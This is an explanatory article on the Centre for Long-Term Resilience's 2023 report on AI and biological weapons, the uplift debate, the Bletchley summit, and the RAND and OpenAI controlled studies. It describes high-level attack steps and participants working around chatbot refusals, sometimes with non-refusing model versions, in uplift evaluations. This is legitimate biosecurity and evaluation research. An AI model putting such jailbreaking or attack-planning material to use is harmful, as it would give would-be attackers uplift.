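# The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's 2023 report on AI and biological weapons, and the debate over uplift

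## What the October 2023 report argued

*AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development* is a report on how artificial intelligence might help someone develop and release a biological weapon. Cassidy Nelson and Sophie Rose wrote it for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that works on AI, biosecurity and how governments manage large risks. Much of CLTR's output is workshops, briefings and reports for the UK government. The publication list in CLTR's *Our Work* dates the report to 18 October 2023, two weeks before the UK government's AI Safety Summit. Other authors often cite it as *Understanding AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*, sometimes with Rose's name first.

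A biological weapon combines a harmful biological agent with a means of spreading it. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons since 1975, and Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape*, counted 185 states that had signed it. The convention binds governments, but individuals and small groups carried out the best-known attacks of recent decades. Such attacks have required expertise. The 2001 letter attacks in the United States killed five people and infected 17 others. Investigators concluded that the perpetrator had specialist skill and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment, according to Chin (2025) in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*. By 2023 the worry was that AI could give some of that skill to people who lack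 it, or help people who already have it do something worse.

A broad worry about AI and biological weapons gives a government little to act on. Nelson and Rose wrote in *Report launch*, the announcement on CLTR's website, that they wanted to make "a more specific case for where and how" AI tools might contribute to misuse. They went through the development of a weapon step by step, from malicious intention to deliberate release, and asked what AI could change at each step. Officials can use a claim about a particular step to identify a safeguard for it and compare that safeguard with others.

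### Uplift

Uplift is the added ability AI gives a person to cause harm, compared with what they could do without it. If a chatbot supplies only what a search engine would have turned up in the same afternoon, the uplift is close to zero, however alarming the chatbot's answer looks. Some months before the CLTR report, Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at the University of Oxford, asked for studies that measure how much AI systems provide beyond what people can already get from the internet, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023).

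Walsh illustrates such a comparison with a fairly knowledgeable person who has a fixed amount of time to get past a single safeguard. The same person is imagined making the attempt with a search engine alone, and with a search engine and a chatbot without safety training. If both attempts succeed or both fail, AI has made no difference. Its net effect is how often only the AI-assisted attempt succeeds, minus how often only the unassisted one does. The subtraction is needed because a chatbot can also hinder an attacker. Sandbrink noted that the false information language models sometimes produce could mislead a malicious user. Walsh thought it reasonable to assume that the chatbot helps the attacker on balance in this case, but found no data on how much. Without knowing the size of the increase in risk, a risk manager cannot tell whether it is tolerable.

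Uplift also varies with the person. An explanation of basic laboratory work may help a novice a great deal but a virologist not at all. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) therefore concluded that policymakers should assess specific combinations of user, tool and scenario separately. No single number measures "the uplift from AI", and a result for one group on one task is weak evidence about a different group on a different task.

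### Language models and biological tools

AI here covers two different technologies. A large language model (LLM), such as ChatGPT, is a general AI system trained mainly on text, which answers questions and, in newer versions, carries out tasks. A biological tool is a specialised system trained on biological data such as protein or genetic sequences. Scientists use these tools, for instance, to predict the shape of a protein or to design a new one. In a March 2024 CLTR paper, *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk from AI-enabled biological tools*, Smith, Rose and colleagues call them "narrow but highly capable".

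Sandbrink argued that LLMs and biological tools would change the danger in different ways. An LLM can draw together many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise considerations the beginner would not have known to ask about. It mostly makes existing knowledge easier to use, so it would mainly let more people attempt harm. A biological tool is of little use to a beginner, but it might help a skilled user design an agent worse than those found in nature, which would increase the maximum harm a single attack could do. Sandbrink added that more predictable weapons might also appeal more to states, some of which have built biological weapons and left them unused, partly because they could not rely on the effects.

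Together, the two effects give four cases. With neither technology, only a few actors can cause harm on a large scale. LLMs alone would put today's capabilities within reach of more people, while biological tools alone would increase the maximum harm that today's few capable actors could cause. The combination would put that greater harm within reach of more people, the case that worried Sandbrink most. Nelson and Rose covered both technologies, with particular attention to tools with specialised capabilities in the life sciences. A few months later, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio cited the CLTR report alongside Sandbrink for both effects, lower barriers and greater maximum harm, in its advice to the US standards agency (Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan, 2024, *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*).

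The distinction matters for policy because a safeguard for one technology may not work for the other. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous questions has no effect on a specialised program that a scientist downloads and runs. Halstead wrote in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that public attention had gone mainly to the "controversial hypothesis" that chatbots could help novices. Biological tools had received less attention, though Halstead thought some could pose major risks.

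Walsh doubted the claim about the ceiling, arguing that nothing suggests an AI tool's design would be beyond the reach of conventional laboratory methods, given enough rounds of trial and error. That seems right in principle, but real attackers do not have unlimited rounds. If a tool cuts a hundred rounds to ten, a group can achieve more before its money or luck runs out. The claim about the ceiling then becomes a claim about time and cost, which researchers could in theory measure.

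In practice, biological tools had hardly begun to do so. Walsh cites one machine-learning method that beat a traditional engineering method nearly 29-fold, but its developers had spent more than a year building it, and nobody tested what the traditional method could have achieved in that time. The version that did best on one task also did worst on a very similar one. Choosing a fair baseline is therefore as difficult for biological tools as it is for chatbots.

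The boundary between LLMs and biological tools has also blurred since 2023. Sandbrink expected this, suggesting that LLMs could let people control biological tools in plain language, or that LLMs trained further on biological data could become the most powerful biological tools. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was describing something close to the first possibility. Its *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole scientific workflow. Lower barriers and a higher ceiling remain separate effects, but it is now harder to attribute each to one kind of product.

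### The risk chain

To decide where uplift would matter, Nelson and Rose needed a picture of the whole process, and Nelson had already helped to draw one. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, had asked whether the greater danger came from the many people with few resources or from the few with a great many. They modelled an attack as a risk chain: a sequence of steps from a malicious intention to the release of a biological agent, all of which must succeed for harm to occur. If the steps are independent, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

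P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N

Sandberg and Nelson also assumed that an actor's chance of succeeding at each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve, from near zero for the weakest to near certainty for the strongest. They further assumed that the number of actors falls steeply as power rises, from very many weak ones to very few strong ones.

Suppose there are a thousand weak actors for every strong one, that a weak actor has a 10% chance of succeeding at each step and a strong actor 80%, and that everyone tries once. If an attack takes six steps, the thousand weak actors together can expect 0.001 successful attacks and the one strong actor 0.26, so the strong actor is far more likely to be responsible for an attack. If it takes two steps, the weak actors can expect ten successes and the strong actor 0.64. These numbers are invented, but Sandberg and Nelson found the same pattern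 in their own model, where the likely perpetrator is powerful but weaker actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of necessary steps falls. They also found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on what an actor can do.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) summarises the chain as one that can begin with a merely "irresponsible" or "misguided" intention. The CLTR report dealt with the malicious case. Walsh sets out six steps and roughly rates the chance of success at each, based on the time, cost, knowledge and resources it requires and the safeguards against it. The ratings are illustrative and rest on judgement.

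| Step | What it involves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | Someone forms the intention to cause harm | High |
| Idea | They settle on a means and a plan | High |
| Sequence | They obtain the biological data they need | High |
| Biosystem | They turn the data into a physical agent | Low |
| Testing | They find out whether it works | Low |
| Dispersal | They release it | Medium |

The steps rated hardest take place in a laboratory and are hard largely because they require tacit knowledge, practical skill that is learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, compared laboratory biology to a trade learned almost by apprenticeship, and remarked that having the recipe for a soufflé does not mean you can bake one. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge: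 manual skill, such as using a pipette well; small adjustments that nobody has written down but that an expert could explain; and knowledge spread across a team of people with different training. An AI assistant might supply some of the last two but would do little for manual skill. How much protection this barrier still provides became a central point of dispute with skeptics.

An example, again with invented numbers, shows why it matters which step AI improves. If the first three steps each have a 90% chance of success, the fourth 10%, and the last two 50% each, the chance of completing all six is about 1.8%. If AI raises the fourth step from 10% to 20%, the total doubles to 3.6%. Raising one of the early steps from 90% to 100% also adds ten percentage points to that step, but increases the total by only a ninth, to 2.0%. Even if AI made all three early steps certain, the total would reach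 just 2.5%.

Walsh reached the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that AI's effect on making, testing and releasing an agent probably deserves more study than its effect on planning. A test of whether a chatbot improves someone's written plan measures help with steps that were already fairly easy, so even a clear improvement may change the overall danger very little.

However, Nelson and Rose found, in Chin's summary, that both LLMs and biological tools could help at multiple steps of the chain. Small gains at several steps multiply. In the example above, if AI improved each of the last three steps by a fifth, to 12%, 60% and 60%, the total would rise from 1.8% to 3.1%, an increase of nearly three quarters. Someone who examined each step separately could easily dismiss all three gains as small.

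More drastically, AI might remove a step altogether, which on Sandberg and Nelson's model would favour weaker actors most. Sandbrink raised a version of this possibility, noting that biological tools could also lower barriers if their designs ever became good enough to need no laboratory validation. At the start of 2024, Walsh judged that AI tools could not yet reliably replace any step.

The chain is a simplification, as its users know. Real attacks may skip steps, and the chances of success at different steps are unlikely to be independent, since a person who is good at one laboratory task is probably good at the next. Walsh adds that the likelihood of an attack and its severity affect each other, because a more dangerous agent may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success, and may also provoke a faster public health response, which limits the damage. The lesson about hard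 and easy steps still holds, but these problems are a good reason to distrust any precise figure computed from a chain.

### Sorting the tools, and deciding what to watch

"Biological tools" is a loose label for programs that do very different things, and a government cannot watch all of them equally closely. Nelson and Rose therefore divided them into subcategories and asked what the tools in each can do, how mature those capabilities are, and which uses might carry a high risk of misuse. Maturity matters because it affects how urgently a government needs to act, which a ranking by danger alone would not show. If a capability would be dangerous but so far works badly, someone needs to check on it every few months. If it already works and anyone can download it, the government needs to decide on safeguards now.

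Nelson and Rose wanted this exercise to produce a set of priority capabilities to monitor, so that officials could anticipate a worrying one and write rules aimed at it without holding back the rest of biology. They wanted to keep the rules narrow because they expected the same convergence of AI and biotechnology to bring immense progress, including in personalised medicine and sustainable agriculture.

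The Centre also warned that without a calibrated understanding, people risk overstating the dangers of AI in biology or failing to recognise them. Overstating the threat leads to restrictions on useful research and damages the credibility of those who give the warning, while missing it leaves no time to build defences. The report did not predict that AI would soon put biological weapons in everyone's hands, and readers who think it did will misjudge how later evidence bears on it.

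The report was a structured analysis, not an experiment. Nelson and Rose took an existing model of how an attack unfolds and considered where the known capabilities of AI tools might apply to it. This kind of analysis can identify where uplift would matter if it existed and which claims are worth testing, but it cannot measure how much uplift a real person would get from a real system. Sandbrink, whose paper has the same limit, called the risks it describes "still largely speculative" and asked for robust evidence.

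Monitoring was the part of the programme that others could take up most directly. According to the University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*, CLTR and the American research organisation RAND later began work on a "risk register" for AI-powered biological tools. In slides for a February 2026 seminar, ACHS (2026), a health security centre in Asia, describes an assessment that began with 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments, and narrowed them to 57. The assessment then scored tools on their maturity, their availability and the capabilities relevant to misuse, which are close to the questions Nelson and Rose had asked in 2023.

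## The UK AI Safety Summit and the question of influence

The CLTR report came out two weeks before governments, AI companies and researchers met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Biological misuse was high on the agenda and CLTR attended, but the report was almost certainly published too late to have put the subject there. It is more plausible that the report influenced how officials treated the subject once they had chosen it, though the government's own papers contain little evidence of this.

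### The order of events

The UK government settled the summit's scope before CLTR's report came out. Its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), first appeared on 25 September, more than three weeks earlier. In it the government identified two categories of risk, misuse and loss of control over advanced systems. Its first example of misuse was a bad actor using new AI capabilities in "biological or cyber-attacks". The summit would focus mainly on frontier AI, the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, but the scope also included a few narrow systems with dangerous capabilities. Officials edited the page until 31 October. The latest changes they logged added a list of attendees, a summary of earlier events and the date of an online question session, so there is no sign that they rewrote the scope after reading CLTR's work.

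Nelson and Rose published their report on 18 October. The UK government released its discussion paper for the summit, with two annexes, on 25 October. In the accompanying announcement, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the government repeated that the summit would focus on misuse by non-state actors. It could have added a footnote to the discussion paper in the intervening week, but it hardly had time to rethink a paper that eight outside experts had also reviewed.

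Officials could have seen a draft of the report, since CLTR briefs them regularly. If it influenced them, some trace of it might remain in what they wrote.

### What the government wrote about biology

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, the main discussion paper, was background reading and not a statement of policy. On biology, it said that experts disagree about the size of the risk and that the impact of current systems on biological and chemical security "is still limited". It said that general models could already give tailored scientific explanations and some help planning and troubleshooting experiments. It also said that significant barriers to novel laboratory work remained, though better models and more laboratory automation might lower some of them.

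The government also conceded that nobody knew whether frontier AI added anything to existing tools such as web search, because studies did not yet control for those tools. This question of uplift was still open a week before a summit partly devoted to the danger.

Six of the passage's sixteen notes (193 to 208) cite *The Convergence of Artificial Intelligence and the Life Sciences*, a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Officials relied on it for some of their most important judgements, including that experts disagree and that barriers remain in the laboratory. Other notes cite Soice and colleagues on whether chatbots widen access to risky biotechnology, and Sandbrink on biological tools, but none cites Nelson and Rose.

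The CLTR report's publication date alone does not explain its omission. Officials cited the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report as "forthcoming", so they were willing to use unpublished work. If a draft of the CLTR report had been important to them, they could have cited it in the same way.

CLTR does appear indirectly elsewhere in the paper. In August 2023 it had published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues, 2023), a general guide to AI risk, with the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. The guide was meant to give the government a framework for understanding and responding to AI risks, according to CLTR's *Paper launch*. Officials cited the guide twice, both times in a passage about bias and fairness.

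The annexes add little more. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* and did the research between April and September 2023, before the CLTR report appeared. *Future risks of frontier AI* cites the joint guide but credits only the Turing Institute. The experts it thanks include two of the guide's five authors, Ardi Janjeva and Shahar Avin, under their Turing and Cambridge affiliations, but nobody from CLTR. It mentions biological weapons once, in one of five future scenarios, in which intelligence services learn in 2030 that terrorist groups are trying to develop them with highly capable open-source AI.

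The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, which draws partly on intelligence assessments, addresses the threat more directly. It lists "weapon instruction" among the most significant risks because AI could help violent groups assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological attacks. Groups would still need components, manufacturing equipment and tacit knowledge. Officials thought these barriers had been falling and that AI could speed this up, but they judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (a probability of at least 95% on the scale they used) still impede sophisticated physical attacks up to 2025.

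This is close to the previous section's picture of easy planning and hard laboratory work. But Annex B has no notes to show where the judgement came from, and the importance of tacit knowledge was widely recognised in biosecurity long before October 2023.

### Where the two papers differ

Nelson and Rose paid particular attention to specialised tools. The introduction to the government's discussion paper excludes powerful narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but a diagram of the summit's scope includes narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, with "AI models for bioengineering" as the example. The paper's biology passage also describes tools that can already design simple new proteins. Officials noted that developers often release such tools openly, which makes safeguards hard to apply, and expected general models to make the tools easier to use.

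Anyone who knew the CLTR report would have found this familiar, but the note on biological tools cites Sandbrink's earlier paper. The government's paper lacks the report's more distinctive parts. Officials used no risk chain, did not sort biological tools by type and maturity, and proposed no list of capabilities to monitor.

Biological tools received even less attention at the summit itself. François-Philippe Champagne, Canada's innovation minister, chaired a roundtable on misuse, but its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) refers only to general models. It records that GPT-4 and its equivalents make it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated actors to carry out attacks, including designing biological or chemical weapons, and that this risk will grow as models improve and spread. Participants wanted governments to add to the companies' own safeguards, especially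 through testing.

"Slightly easier" is a modest claim, but a stronger one than the government had been willing to make a week earlier, when it was unclear whether the models improved on web search at all. The summary cites no study to justify the change. It is best read as a record of what the participants were prepared to endorse rather than as a finding about uplift.

In the Bletchley Declaration, the summit's joint statement, the participating countries expressed particular concern about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, which the government had already paired in September. The declaration shows that biological misuse had become an acceptable subject for a diplomatic text, a real change from a year earlier, but nothing in it points to CLTR's analysis in particular.

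### Influence by other routes

The report most likely to have informed the discussion at Bletchley Park was the government's own. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a statement of 9 November, ministers said that the discussion paper and demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce, the government's new research team for advanced AI, had informed the attendees. Hogarth (2023), the Taskforce's chair, reported just before the summit that it had 11 partner organisations, working on biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour by AI. Ministers therefore had a source of advice on biology inside government.

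CLTR as an organisation has a better claim to influence than the report does. Jess Whittlestone, its head of AI policy, was an author of the joint guide with CETaS. Her GovAI profile also lists *Frontier AI Regulation*, a paper about what it terms "frontier AI" models, and *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, which the government cited in its discussion paper on the limits of testing. The government acknowledged that its definition of frontier AI built on existing ones from civil society and companies, but did not name them. Whittlestone and her co-authors plausibly helped to supply the summit's vocabulary, but this concerns AI policy in general and is unconnected with the report on biological weapons.

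CLTR was also on the UK government's list of confirmed attendees, as were the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaign mainly about harms that AI is already causing. With only about 100 places at the summit, an invitation is evidence of access, but it does not show whose views prevailed.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) has made fairly restrained claims about its own influence. Its account of its work lists policy proposals on both AI and biosecurity from September 2022, more than a year before the summit, but does not credit CLTR with any decision about the summit. If CLTR did help to put biological misuse on the agenda, it more likely did so through this longer period of advice than through a report published after the agenda was set.

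In a notice for its 2023 annual report, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *2023 Annual Report*, CLTR called 2023 "a pivotal year" for influencing resilience to extreme risks and praised the UK's progress on AI safety. It again did not take credit for the summit. Longterm Wiki's own summary, a second-hand account, mentions contributions to Bletchley Park but does not specify them.

The documented influence therefore consists of a few citations of other work by CLTR or its staff, none of it about biology. On biology, the government and CLTR agreed, but that is much weaker evidence of influence. Biosecurity is a small field in which drafts circulate before publication, as the government's use of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report shows, and people in it often reach similar conclusions from the same material. Private briefings may have mattered more, but establishing that would require minutes,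 emails or testimony from officials.

### Did the summit choose the wrong risks?

Some critics thought the agenda itself was a mistake, whoever had influenced it. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, calling the summit a "missed opportunity" dominated by large technology companies, nen.press reported. They were concerned about the communities and workers most affected by AI. On this view, ministers were giving their limited attention to disasters that might never happen while people were already losing out because of biased or careless uses of AI.

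The government's own advisers had some sympathy with this. In Annex A, the Government Office for Science wrote that focusing on unpredictable future risks while neglecting clear near-term ones "would be inefficient". It argued that work on today's harms also helps prepare for some future ones, because people learn which protections work.

The government replied that it was not dismissing misinformation, bias or job losses, but thought that existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, and each country's domestic processes were better places to deal with them. *After the Summit* (2023), a paper in the University of Southampton's archive, argues that no other forum was about to produce shared knowledge of long-term risks, and that it is "not obvious" that the summit's effort had materially held back cooperation on nearer-term ones. The Center for Strategic and International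 Studies, a Washington think tank, acknowledged the controversy over long-term risks in its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, but also judged the summit a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

These replies are reasonable about the division of labour, but they do less to answer the complaint about who attended, since a meeting of 100 people inevitably gives some groups more of a hearing than others. The summit also separated speculative risks from present ones less sharply than the argument around it suggests. One roundtable dealt with crime, elections and inequality, and its summary described known societal risks as "an existential threat to democracy".

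Biological misuse does not fit neatly on either side of this dispute. People have carried out biological attacks, so the danger does not depend on a future machine with goals of its own, but in 2023 no one had measured how much AI added to it. The sensible response was to fund such measurement, and the participants' call for more testing was at least a step towards that.

### CLTR's advice in 2024

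After the summit, CLTR returned to biological tools, which had received little attention in the discussions at Bletchley Park. It published the paper by Smith, Rose and colleagues on 27 March 2024 and another in July on AI's near-term impact on biological misuse. It also issued a statement explaining why it recommended risk assessments over evaluations for biological tools.

An evaluation tests a model directly, usually by setting it tasks and marking the results. A risk assessment is broader and can be done largely on paper. Assessors consider what a tool is for, how well it works, who can obtain it, and what else a malicious user would need. The summit had pushed governments towards evaluations. Participants in the roundtable on AI developers looked to the new AI Safety Institutes in the UK and the United States for standardised tests.

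Testing makes sense for a chatbot because, as the government admitted in its discussion paper, developers cannot reliably predict which abilities a larger general model will have. Several features of biological tools favour CLTR's preference. Each tool does a narrow job, which its developers have often described in a scientific paper, so there is less to discover by testing it. Checking whether a worrying design works could also mean making it, which would create the hazard the test was meant to measure. There are also far too many tools for a government to test them all in depth.

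Risk assessments also have a weakness, because they depend on judgement and assessors can overlook a capability that nobody has thought to look for. The two methods probably work best in sequence, with a quick assessment first to find the few tools that deserve careful, safe testing.

Officials and ministers continued to hear from CLTR. By its own account of spring 2024, it was advising the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on regulating frontier AI and had sent the Cabinet Office six commentaries on draft assessments of long-running risks. It joined a roundtable with technology secretary Michelle Donelan before the next AI summit, in Seoul, and gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into engineering biology. It also commented on the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, which the UK had commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to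 lead.

This is good evidence that CLTR had access, and it is stronger than any evidence linking its 2023 report to Bletchley Park. It does not show that ministers adopted the advice on biological tools. CLTR's account mentions no government decision to assess these tools systematically, and the clearest attempt to do so was the risk register that CLTR itself later began with RAND.

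## The skeptics' case and the first controlled studies

By late 2023, several researchers thought the fear of AI-assisted biological weapons went beyond the evidence. They argued that chatbots mostly repeated what was already online, that attackers lacked laboratory skill more than information, and that governments were making rules based on speculation. None of the main critics singled out the CLTR report. Some wrote about a particular experiment or policy paper, while others addressed the wider claim, which Nelson and Rose had not made, that AI would soon let untrained people make biological weapons.

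### Alarming answers without a comparison

Much of the early worry drew on a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people without scientific training spent an hour questioning chatbots about how someone might start a pandemic. From what the groups reported at the end, Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make the most dangerous agents accessible even to people with little or no laboratory training.

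No group tried the same task without a chatbot, so the exercise cannot show any uplift. The participants could also use search engines on their own devices, which makes it even harder to tell what the chatbots contributed. Soice and colleagues called it a qualitative classroom exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and published because the answers worried them. It does show that chatbots of the time would discuss the subject fairly freely. Within eight months, RAND and OpenAI had both run studies comparing groups with and without a chatbot.

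### Fifteen teams at RAND

RAND's *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), a newsletter announcing preliminary findings, went out on 17 October, the day before CLTR published its report. It raised the possibility that kinds of attack that had failed for lack of knowledge could succeed with AI's help. The final results followed in January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The paper cites a sample of the debate it was meant to inform, including Sandbrink, Soice and colleagues, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, but not the CLTR report.

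In the main part of the study, twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups, such as a doomsday cult or a terrorist faction. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack under one of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others also had one of two unnamed chatbots, A or B. The tools were assigned to teams at random.

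Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans for biological and operational feasibility, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues multiplied the two scores and took the square root, so that a high operational score could not make up for a very low biological one. One team scored 4.5 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it an overall score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have been 2.88.

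Teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, those with chatbot A 3.64, and those with chatbot B 2.96. Together, the eight chatbot teams averaged slightly lower than the internet-only teams, by 0.22 points. The judges considered none of the plans satisfactory.

The debriefings suggest some reasons. Chatbot A refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web, which one team said "just saves time". Chatbot B gave more information, but its users had to check it. The result is therefore weak evidence about a model that never refuses, because both chatbots had their safety training in place.

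Mouton and colleagues also gave chatbots to three extra teams in one scenario. Two, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, wrote the worst and third-worst plans of all fifteen. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting round a chatbot's refusals, wrote the best plan, which scored 5.24. Judging by the chat logs and interviews, the team did well because its members read scientific papers carefully, not because of the chatbot. The judges also left this plan out of a round of discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

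Who was on a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. But no team of novices worked without one, so nobody could say how much chatbots had helped novices, and the possibility of such help was what worried people most.

### A hundred people at OpenAI

OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* on 31 January 2024. The paper starts by distinguishing wider access to known threats from the creation of new ones, and cites Nelson and Rose, along with Sandbrink, for the distinction. The citation is clearer evidence of the CLTR report's influence than anything in the British government's summit papers. OpenAI tested only access, which it considered the more immediate risk.

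The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, again chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists had a special version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary one. Working alone, each person answered five research questions, one for each stage from the first idea to release, and typically spent 20 to 30 minutes on each. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the model.

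On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Completeness rose by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students, though OpenAI warned that this might only reflect how much text language models write. Nobody worked noticeably faster, and originality was low throughout. OpenAI summed this up as "at most a mild uplift", too small to be statistically significant. The students lost time trying to get round refusals that the biologists never met, so the results don't show that experts gain more than students.

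### What "no significant difference" can show

A difference is conventionally called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A result that fails this test may mean that the chatbot had no effect, or that the study was too small to distinguish its effect from the differences between people.

If chatbots made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.22 points or more about 64% of the time, so RAND's study shows no sign of an effect. But the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Teams without a chatbot averaged 3.52, so a gain of 0.8 would be more than a fifth. The comparison for chatbot A alone had only four teams on each side, and its data cannot exclude a gain of nearly two points. RAND's result makes a huge benefit unlikely for similar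 teams using those chatbots, but a moderate one is still possible.

OpenAI had more people, but not enough. A common rule of thumb gives the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect:

n ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the size of the effect, measured in standard deviations (the typical spread between individuals). With 25 people in each group, d is 0.8, which statisticians conventionally call large. To detect an effect half that size, OpenAI would have needed 100 people in each of its four groups. It acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects, and said it stopped at 100 people in total because of cost, time and the wish not to spread dangerous knowledge.

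Another dispute concerned the statistics. At a 5% threshold, about one in twenty tests can be expected to look significant by luck, so researchers often apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI did this because it had compared several measures across several tasks. It conceded in a footnote that total accuracy would have been significant if tested alone and without the correction.

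Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused on the footnote. He argued that the correction is meant for studies that search many comparisons for a significant result, whereas this one set out to answer one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. That is a good objection, and OpenAI's headline should have reflected it. Some of Marcus's other evidence is weaker. On one task, four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, against one of 25 without it, which he presented as a fourfold increase. If the model made no difference, a split at least that favourable to it would still occur about one time in six. Marcus also noted that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses landing the same way. But the same people did all five tasks, so a slightly more able group could have done better on every one.

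OpenAI itself raised the more basic problem that ordinary statistical tests are designed mainly to avoid false alarms, while a warning system should put more weight on not missing a real danger. By that standard, a consistent but uncertain gain of nearly a point among experts justified a larger study and was not very reassuring in the meantime.

Public statements were often less careful. RAND's abstract stated that existing models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, although the study had measured the quality of written plans. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) thought both organisations might have overstated their results, since neither had tested whether anyone could make anything. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* quotes a US commission on biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that LLMs did not significantly increase the risk because they offered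 nothing that was not already on the internet. Mouton was more guarded about later models, telling DailyAI that they might yet close the knowledge gap.

### Skill that instructions leave out

If information were the main obstacle, biological attacks ought to be more common. OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material its participants found with an ordinary search, and inferred that the bottleneck was probably access to laboratories and expertise. Mouton and colleagues point to a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over fifty years. Only 36 involved a biological weapon, about one in 5,800, and the median death toll was zero.

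Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, had been making this case long before chatbots. She and a colleague interviewed scientists, technicians and managers who had worked in the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls veterans of the American programme telling her that they had needed about two decades to understand their agents well enough, even with recruits from the best universities. A Soviet centre founded in the 1970s and staffed by eminent civilian scientists took about five years, with training from experienced weapons scientists.

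She also asked a former Soviet weapons scientist whether terrorists could do it, and he said it was easy. She then had him go through the process stage by stage. At each stage he thought of something else they would have to know, until he conceded that it was not so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way. This evidence conflicts less with Nelson and Rose's analysis than it seems to, because AI can only lower obstacles that exist.

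Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, applies this history to AI. She disputes a claim that officials and analysts have made about each new technology since the 1980s, that it makes expertise unnecessary, rather than any single report. In one of her examples, the Soviet programme sent a finished design to a factory in Kazakhstan. Even with detailed protocols and samples, production took five years. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments.

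Some have replied that an AI assistant can supply such know-how by answering questions as they arise. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers that a beginner cannot tell good advice from bad, and that someone skilled has to adapt even correct advice to local conditions. Some skill is unconscious, so nobody writes it down for a model to learn, and a team's shared knowledge tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Secrecy makes these problems worse, because a covert group cannot organise itself in the ways that help people learn.

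Brent and McKelvey (2025) later made the most direct challenge in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a RAND paper. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge and so create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed a series of complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and earlier efforts by scientists to document difficult laboratory work. They use these cases to list what makes a technical project succeed, and a language model can describe everything on the list in words. They then questioned three models released in 2024 about a test case and judged the guidance accurate. In the June 2025 preprint, they state their conclusion more bluntly and treat the belief that weapons development requires tacit knowledge as a mistake.

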